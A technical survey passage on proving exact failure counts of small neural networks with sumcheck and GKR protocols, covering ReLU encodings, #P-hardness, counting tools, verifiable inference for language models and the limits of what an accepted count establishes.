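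ReLU is the hard part of the network to express in field arithmetic. In the braking network, a hidden neuron's products can add up to any whole number from $-161{,}925$ to 161,925. A polynomial that equals ReLU on this range has roots at 0 and at all 161,925 negative numbers in the range, but it is not zero everywhere, so by the root bound its degree is at least 161,926. *SafetyNets* (2017) avoids the problem by squaring the sum instead of applying ReLU, but this only works for networks built to use squaring.

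For ordinary networks, *Towards Secure and Private AI* names two techniques, bit decomposition and lookup tables. With bit decomposition, the prover supplies the bits of the sum. For a 19-bit number $s$ with sign bit $s_{18}$,

$s = -2^{18}s_{18} + \sum_{i=0}^{17} 2^i s_i$

$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = (1 - s_{18}) \sum_{i=0}^{17} 2^i s_i$

Both equations have low degree. The verifier also checks that every $s_i(1 - s_i)$ is 0, which forces each $s_i$ to be a bit. *zkDL* (2023) proves ReLU inside sumcheck with the same weights, which are powers of two with the last one negated.

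With a lookup table, the prover shows that each pair of input and output occurs in a fixed list of correct pairs. A random combination first turns each pair into a single field element. If the prover looks up the elements $a_1, \dots, a_M$ and the table entry $v$ should occur $m(v)$ times, the verifier checks the equation

$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \dfrac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_{v} \dfrac{m(v)}{Z - v}$

at a random point $Z$. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses this method to prove that a language model with integer arithmetic produced a given text. The number of lookups must be smaller than $p$, because $p$ copies of a wrong value would add up to $p/(Z - a)$, which is 0 in the field. One lookup per hidden neuron on each of the $2^{40}$ inputs makes about 9 trillion lookups. This is far too many for the 31-bit prime that Solberg uses, unless the prover splits them into groups, but not for $2^{61} - 1$.

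To prove that a value was rounded correctly, as in $c = \lfloor s/2 \rfloor$, the prover can show that $s - 2c$ is 0 or 1. For $s = 5$, the correct answer is $c = 2$. But in arithmetic modulo 101, $c = 53$ also passes, because $5 - 2 \cdot 53 = -101$, which is 0 modulo 101. The verifier must therefore also check that $c$ is small. Solberg needs two lookups for each rounded value for this reason, and a third if the shift can go in the other direction.

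When the goal is a count, these shortcuts require the prover to supply the bits or rounded values for every input, which makes tables of $2^{40}$ entries with no short description. The verifier cannot evaluate the tables' multilinear extensions on its own, so the prover has to commit to them cryptographically, and soundness then depends on the commitment. Computing every bit with Boolean adders avoids this dependence, which is why the braking network needs 9,400 gates.

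### Counting over part of the domain

Often only some of the $2^n$ inputs matter. If the circuit $A$ outputs 1 on exactly those inputs, the failure probability is the conditional probability of $F$ given $A$, which is a ratio of two counts. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this ratio the violation rate. Their example is a small network with two inputs, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives $101^2 = 10{,}201$ input pairs. The network violates its specification on 8,951 of these pairs, or 87.7%.

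In a circuit, each of these inputs takes seven bits, which can also encode the numbers 101 to 127, so $A$ must reject those. Dividing the count by $2^{14}$ instead of 10,201 would give a failure probability of only 54.6%.

The most common restricted domain is the set of images close to a given one. Baluta and colleagues count the images that differ from a reference image in at most $k$ pixels but lead to a different output. If the pixels are black or white, the circuit inverts those that are black in the reference image, adds up the resulting bits and compares the sum with $k$. The number of images in the domain needs no proof, because it is

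$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}$

For an image with $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels and $k = 3$, there are 80,315,705 images that differ from the reference in at most $k$ pixels. Comparing an image with the reference takes about 4,000 gates, but the sum now runs over 784 variables. A prover that goes through every input would have to process $2^{784}$ images to count the failures among about 80 million.

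It is much better to let the variables describe the changes to the image, because this takes 30 variables instead of 784. Three 10-bit numbers can specify which pixels to flip, with 0 meaning no flip, and a circuit of about 5,000 gates turns them into the network's input image. The three numbers must be in increasing order, with only 0 allowed to repeat, because otherwise an image with three flipped pixels would be counted six times.

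The same method helps with other wasteful encodings. Kresse and colleagues encode numerical features with a thermometer code, which writes a value as that many ones followed by zeros. Their formula includes a check that the code is valid, since only 21 of the roughly one million 20-bit strings are valid codes. Sumcheck could instead sum over the bits of a 5-bit number, reject values above 20 and generate the code with a circuit, which would save 15 variables per feature.

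### Why counting failures is #P-hard

In the worst case, counting a network's failures is no easier than counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula, even for binarized networks with one hidden layer. Baluta and colleagues show this by turning any formula in conjunctive normal form into such a network.

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and $-1$ for false.
2. Each clause becomes a hidden neuron. A variable gets weight 1 if it occurs in the clause directly and $-1$ if it occurs negated. For a clause with $m$ literals, the bias is $m - 1$.
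3. The output neuron adds up the hidden neurons, again as $\pm 1$, and subtracts the number of clauses.

A neuron outputs 1 if its sum is at least 0, and $-1$ otherwise. If all $m$ literals of a clause are false, the weighted inputs add up to $-m$, so the neuron's sum is $-1$. One true literal raises it to 1. The output neuron's sum reaches 0 only if every clause is true.

The printed proof has two small errors. It sets the bias to $m$, which would make every clause neuron output 1 on every input. It also gives each occurrence of a variable its own input, but all occurrences of the same variable must share one input to preserve the count.

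For $\varphi = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$, the hidden neurons test $x_1 + x_2 + 1 \geq 0$ and $-x_1 + x_3 + 1 \geq 0$, and the output neuron tests $q_1 + q_2 - 2 \geq 0$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the hidden neurons' outputs. If the specification requires the network to always output $-1$, its failures are exactly the four satisfying assignments of $\varphi$, so a fast method for counting failures would solve #SAT. A failure predicate is a circuit of polynomial size, so counting failures is also in #P and is therefore #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks, also by matching satisfying assignments with failures.

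Deciding only whether any failures exist is easier, but still hard. Henzinger and colleagues prove that this question is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks, which suggests it could be even harder than for real-valued networks, where it is NP-complete. Their proof uses neurons with exponentially many bits, so a circuit for such a network would be exponentially large. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if the precision is fixed, as it is in any network small enough to write out as gates.

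Estimating the number of failures is also hard. An algorithm that always came within, for example, 10% of the true count would reveal whether any failures exist, because it would have to output 0 when there are none and a positive number otherwise. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no fast randomized algorithm can guarantee such estimates for all binarized networks unless NP equals RP, the class of questions that fast randomized algorithms can answer without ever giving a false "yes".

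## For which networks is this feasible, and what would it establish?

A GKR prover can certify the exact failure count of a small network with up to about 40 input bits. But if the weights are public, a verifier with a GPU can repeat the count in minutes. A proof is therefore most useful when the verifier has a very weak computer or the network's owner keeps the weights secret.

### Three input domains

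The braking network reads five 8-bit numbers, so it has $2^{40}$ inputs, and its failure predicate has about 9,400 gates. At the earlier estimate of about a billion gate values per second in a GKR proof, one H100 GPU would take about 120 days, and a thousand would take about three hours. The prime $2^{61} - 1$ is large enough for this count, and its shorter numbers could reduce the time on one GPU to about eight days at best. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest tables that Narang and colleagues timed had $2^{28}$ entries, and $2^{40}$ is 4,096 times as many.

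For black-and-white images with up to three flipped pixels, the amount of computation depends on the network. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a suitable one in *BDD4BNN* (2021) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It takes images of $28 \times 28$ pixels, has hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 binarized neurons, and recognizes 88% of the test digits. The network needs about five gates for each input of each neuron, or roughly 155,000 in total, most of them in the first layer. The circuit that flips the pixels adds another 5,000.

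Three 10-bit numbers specify which pixels to flip, so the prover goes through $2^{30}$ settings, most of them invalid, to cover the 80,315,705 images. This takes about two days on one GPU. Numbering the images consecutively would use only 27 bits and cut the number of settings to an eighth, but the circuit would then need extra gates to turn each number into pixel positions.

The table compares these two domains with the set of all $28 \times 28$ black-and-white images. The times are for one H100. The proof times leave out the extra passes needed when memory runs short, as well as any gates that only copy bits from one layer to the next.

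| Domain | Gates | Count only | GKR proof | Verifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 8-bit inputs, $2^{40}$ in total | 9,400 | 2 minutes | 120 days | milliseconds | feasible with many GPUs |
| Up to three flipped pixels, 80,315,705 images | 160,000 | 2 seconds | 2 days | under a second | feasible, but recounting is far cheaper |
| All $2^{784}$ images | 155,000 | over $10^{219}$ years | over $10^{224}$ years | under a second | impossible for a prover that tries every input |

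The verifier's part would be easy even in the last case. With a randomly chosen 61-bit prime, the verifier would receive about 5 megabytes of messages. But no prover could compute these messages by going through the inputs.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

Zhang and colleagues' tool counts failures without trying every image. It builds a BDD for each neuron's threshold test, then combines the BDDs layer by layer, keeping only the inputs in the chosen domain. If a test requires $k$ of $n$ inputs to be 1, its BDD has $O(k(n - k))$ nodes.

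They tested the tool on ten images, one of each digit. For the network above and up to three flipped pixels, building the diagrams took an average of 6 seconds on one processor core. A similar network with 50 neurons in its first layer took 13 seconds. With up to six flipped pixels, each domain contains about 319 trillion images, and building the diagrams took an average of four minutes for the smaller network. Trying every image in one such domain on a GPU would take nearly six days.

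The tool did much worse when the domain was the entire input space. It needed three hours and 153 million nodes for a network with 36 pixels and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons. At the earlier rate, a GPU could try all $2^{36}$ inputs of this network in about three seconds. The tool exceeded its eight-hour limit on a network with 64 pixels and only ten hidden neurons.

A BDD-based sumcheck prover such as blic might prove the counts for flipped pixels much faster than a GKR prover, but its protocol takes up to $2nS$ rounds for $n$ inputs and $S$ gates. With 784 pixels and 155,000 gates, that is up to about 240 million rounds and 6 gigabytes of messages, so checking the proof could take longer than the count itself, which takes six seconds.

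Decision diagrams are also less promising for networks whose neurons output several bits. *QVIP* (2022) argues that these methods can hardly be extended to such networks because their state space is too large.

### Approximate counts for larger domains

Some counting programs handle larger domains by estimating the count instead of computing it exactly. They add random constraints to the formula one at a time. Each constraint requires a random set of variables to contain an even number of ones, or an odd number, and removes about half of the remaining satisfying assignments. If 50 assignments remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is $50 \times 2^{20}$, or about 52 million.

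Baluta and colleagues used such a program in their tool NPAQ. They tested it on 84 binarized networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and it answered 97.1% of 1,056 counting questions within 24 hours each. Each estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, which means between 556 and 1,800 if there are 1,000 failures. Their tests took 16 times as long when they tightened the factor to 1.1.

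Two of NPAQ's applications have domains too large to enumerate. The fairness application has $2^{66}$ inputs, and the other, which concerns networks that an attacker has trained to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, has $2^{96}$. The robustness questions cover at most about 75 million images each, yet they account for 26 of the 31 timeouts. At the earlier rate, a GPU could try 75 million images in about 0.2 seconds, even with the largest network in the tests.

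Zhang and colleagues compared their exact counts with NPAQ's estimates on 115 robustness questions. Their tool was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast, and 89 of the estimates were within the promised factor. An 80% success rate would give 92 on average, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues made this kind of counting faster and added certificates. Their program handles each binarized neuron directly instead of translating it into clauses, which can produce millions of them for a few hundred neurons. They tested it on 960 robustness questions from the NPAQ benchmark, with a 5,000-second limit for each step. It produced estimates with checked certificates for 827, compared with 41 for an earlier certified counter that used clauses. The exact counter Ganak solved 424, without certificates.

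The certificates show that the program counted correctly for the random constraints it drew. The result is still approximate, with the same 80% guarantee. During development, the certificates revealed a bug that ordinary testing had missed in how the solver handled neurons.

### An exact count for a network with multi-bit numbers

*Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2026) gives a method for computing the exact average output of a ReLU network with rational weights over a grid of inputs. The circuit computes each output as a whole number and compares it with an extra input, so that the number of pairs of network input and extra input that pass the comparison equals the sum of the outputs. The comparison circuit for the prover's weighted sums is similar. If an output can be negative, the circuit first adds a constant, and the user subtracts its contribution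 at the end. Replacing the comparison with a failure predicate would give a count of failures.

One set of experiments used Ganak, an exact model counter, on networks with eight or twelve inputs that output 0 except in a small part of the domain. One of these networks has a single hidden neuron and outputs $\max(0, 1/2 - \sum_i x_i)$. With eight inputs of 12 bits each, the grid has $2^{96}$ points, and the whole calculation took 3.9 seconds. The count was exact, but the grid and the rounding of the outputs put the result 1.5% away from the true integral. Averaging the network's outputs on 134 million random inputs took 5.1 seconds and gave a typical error of 48%.

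Counting lost its advantage over random sampling on a network with two hidden layers, one with 16 neurons and the other with one. Its error was 46%, compared with 24% for sampling, which took slightly longer. Exact counting can therefore cover an enormous domain if the network is simple enough, but Feischl and colleagues had to use a coarser grid for a network with only 17 hidden neurons.

### Proofs that a network ran correctly

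Sumcheck is already used for much larger networks, but the proofs cover only particular inputs. zkLLM combines GKR-style methods with lookup tables to prove the output of a language model. In measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

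Liang and colleagues estimated their proving times by adding up benchmarks of the main operations, not by timing a complete proof. Their figure for a model with 13 billion parameters is 131 seconds. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, fixing the weights in a cryptographic commitment took another 138 to 206 seconds, but the owner has to do this only once per model.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, applied their method to a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-2-70B, by proving only part of the computation. Their prover commits to the values that pass between 163 chunks of the model, then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and three random ones in between. The proof took 1,259 seconds to produce and 46 seconds to check. If exactly one of the 161 middle chunks is wrong, the random sample includes it with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%.

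A smaller model can be slower than a larger one when the hardware or proof system differs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, using 32 processor threads and a text of only 16 tokens.

None of these systems has proved a failure count over a whole domain. The counting tools above cover whole domains, but they either compute exact counts without a proof or certify approximate ones. Proving each of $2^{40}$ inputs separately would take 35 years even at a millisecond per proof, whereas a GKR prover that handles all copies of the braking network together takes about 10 microseconds per input.

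### When the verifier can repeat the count

If the weights are public, the verifier can run the network itself, even without a GPU. One processor core that executes three billion instructions per second, each evaluating a gate on 64 inputs, would finish the count for the braking network in about 15 hours.

The proof starts to help with devices much slower than this. A 32-bit microcontroller running at 100 million instructions per second would need about 37 days for the count, but it could check a sumcheck proof in about a second. If the device's owner trusts someone with a GPU, that person could repeat the count instead, which takes much less computation than producing a proof.

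Many verifiers could share one proof, which takes the prover about as much work as 100,000 verifiers would do by each repeating the count. A recording of one verifier's run would not convince the others, but they can all take part in the same run. In each round, every verifier chooses a random number, and the sum of these numbers modulo $p$ is the challenge. This works for every verifier who chooses honestly, provided that all of them fix their numbers before seeing anyone else's.

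Verifiers who check the proof later need a file whose challenges come from a hash function. This requires a larger prime, which makes the proof slower to produce.

If the network is public and an exact count is unnecessary, the verifier can also use a test that takes much less computation. If it runs the braking network on three million random inputs and sees no failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million.

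### When the weights are secret

A proof is most useful when the network's weights are secret, because the verifier then cannot repeat the count itself. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The circuit then takes the weights as additional inputs, which are the same in all $2^{40}$ copies.

At the end of the GKR protocol, the verifier evaluates the input layer. It can compute the part for the network's ordinary inputs itself, but for the rest it needs one value of the multilinear extension of the weights, which the owner supplies with a proof that the value matches the commitment. The braking network's weights and biases take up only about 550 bits, so this step adds little work.

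The larger increase comes from the multiplications, which need about 3.5 times as many gates when the weights are inputs instead of constants. The circuit grows from 9,400 to roughly 21,000 gates, and the proof would take about nine months on one H100.

The commitment also weakens the soundness guarantee, because an owner with enough computing power might find a second set of weights with the same commitment and use whichever set has fewer failures.

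Liang and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their bound on the probability of accepting a false result. The bound is the sum of the errors of the sumchecks and lookups, the errors of the proofs that values match their commitments, and the probability that the prover solves a discrete logarithm problem. Solving that problem means finding a number $a$ with $g^a = h$, given two elements $g$ and $h$ of a certain group.

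For their smaller models, the errors that do not depend on computing power add up to less than $2^{-209}$. The cryptographic terms are about $2^{-128}$ each, so they determine the overall security. A prover with a large quantum computer could break this commitment by using Shor's algorithm to solve the discrete logarithm problem.

Some commitment schemes also require a trusted setup, because whoever generates their public parameters may learn a secret that makes false proofs possible. Lim and Yong use such a scheme. They generated the parameters themselves for their measurements, but point out that real users would need parameters from a setup they can trust.

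Committing to the weights does not keep them secret during the rest of the protocol either, because the prover's polynomials depend on the weights and the verifier sees thousands of the polynomials' coefficients. The owner has to mask these messages with random values to make the protocol zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Lim and Yong's prototype does not mask them.

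Sampling also takes much less computation than a full count when the network is secret. The owner commits to the weights, the verifier then picks three million random inputs, and the owner proves how many of them fail. For a network with 21,000 gates, this would take about a minute on one GPU, while a full count would take nine months.

The verifier must choose the inputs after the owner has published the commitment. If a hash of the commitment determined the inputs, the owner could keep making new commitments until the sample missed the failures. Lim and Yong measured a similar attack on their own protocol. In that attack, the prover keeps changing its committed values until the random choice avoids the false chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

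### What an accepted count leaves open

An accepted count describes a specific circuit over a specific set of inputs. Relating it to a network's behaviour in use requires several further assumptions.

The number of inputs on which a network fails does not determine how often it fails in use. Suppose the braking network fails on 1,099,511 of its $2^{40}$ inputs, or about one in a million. If real sensor readings always fall within a region of $2^{30}$ inputs that contains all the failures, the network fails on about one in a thousand of the inputs in that region. If the region contains none of the failures, the network never fails in use. The two parties can agree on a more realistic input distribution, but no proof can show that it matches real driving conditions.

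Robustness counts have a similar limitation because each covers only inputs near one image. For the MNIST network with up to two flipped pixels, Zhang and colleagues found an average failure rate of 9.3% over ten images. All the failures were near two of the images, a 1 and a 5, and the network had already misclassified the original 5. A count for any one of the ten images would therefore have been a poor guide to the rest.

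For images with a few flipped pixels, a specification can reasonably require the original digit as the answer. Nobody could write a similar rule for all $2^{784}$ images, because nearly all of them look like random noise and show no digit. A count over that domain would therefore be of little use even if a prover could compute it. A failure predicate also treats all failures alike unless its designer separates them. Zhang and colleagues point out that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable where mistaking a tree for a car is not, so their tool can count the failures for each wrong answer separately.

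Lim and Yong distinguish the soundness of a proof from whether the circuit describes the intended model. In their system, the constraints for some layers accept a small range of results, and Lim and Yong have not proved that all of these lead to the same output. The failure predicate for the braking network avoids this problem by computing every bit exactly. But if its circuit had a wrong rounding rule or a missing carry, the proof would still be valid and the count would be wrong.

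The owner may commit to one network and deploy another. Even if the weights match, a floating-point program can behave differently from the integer network in the proof. Alsmann and colleagues note that verifying a quantized network shows nothing about how it relates to the original.

Lim and Yong measured this difference for language models. Their fixed-point version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, chose the same next token as the floating-point version at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a test text. An earlier version stored some intermediate values with only 12 bits and produced nonsense, but a proof that it had run correctly would have been just as valid.

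For a network as small as the braking controller, the simplest solution is to run the integer version in the car. The proof would still not cover its compiler or hardware.
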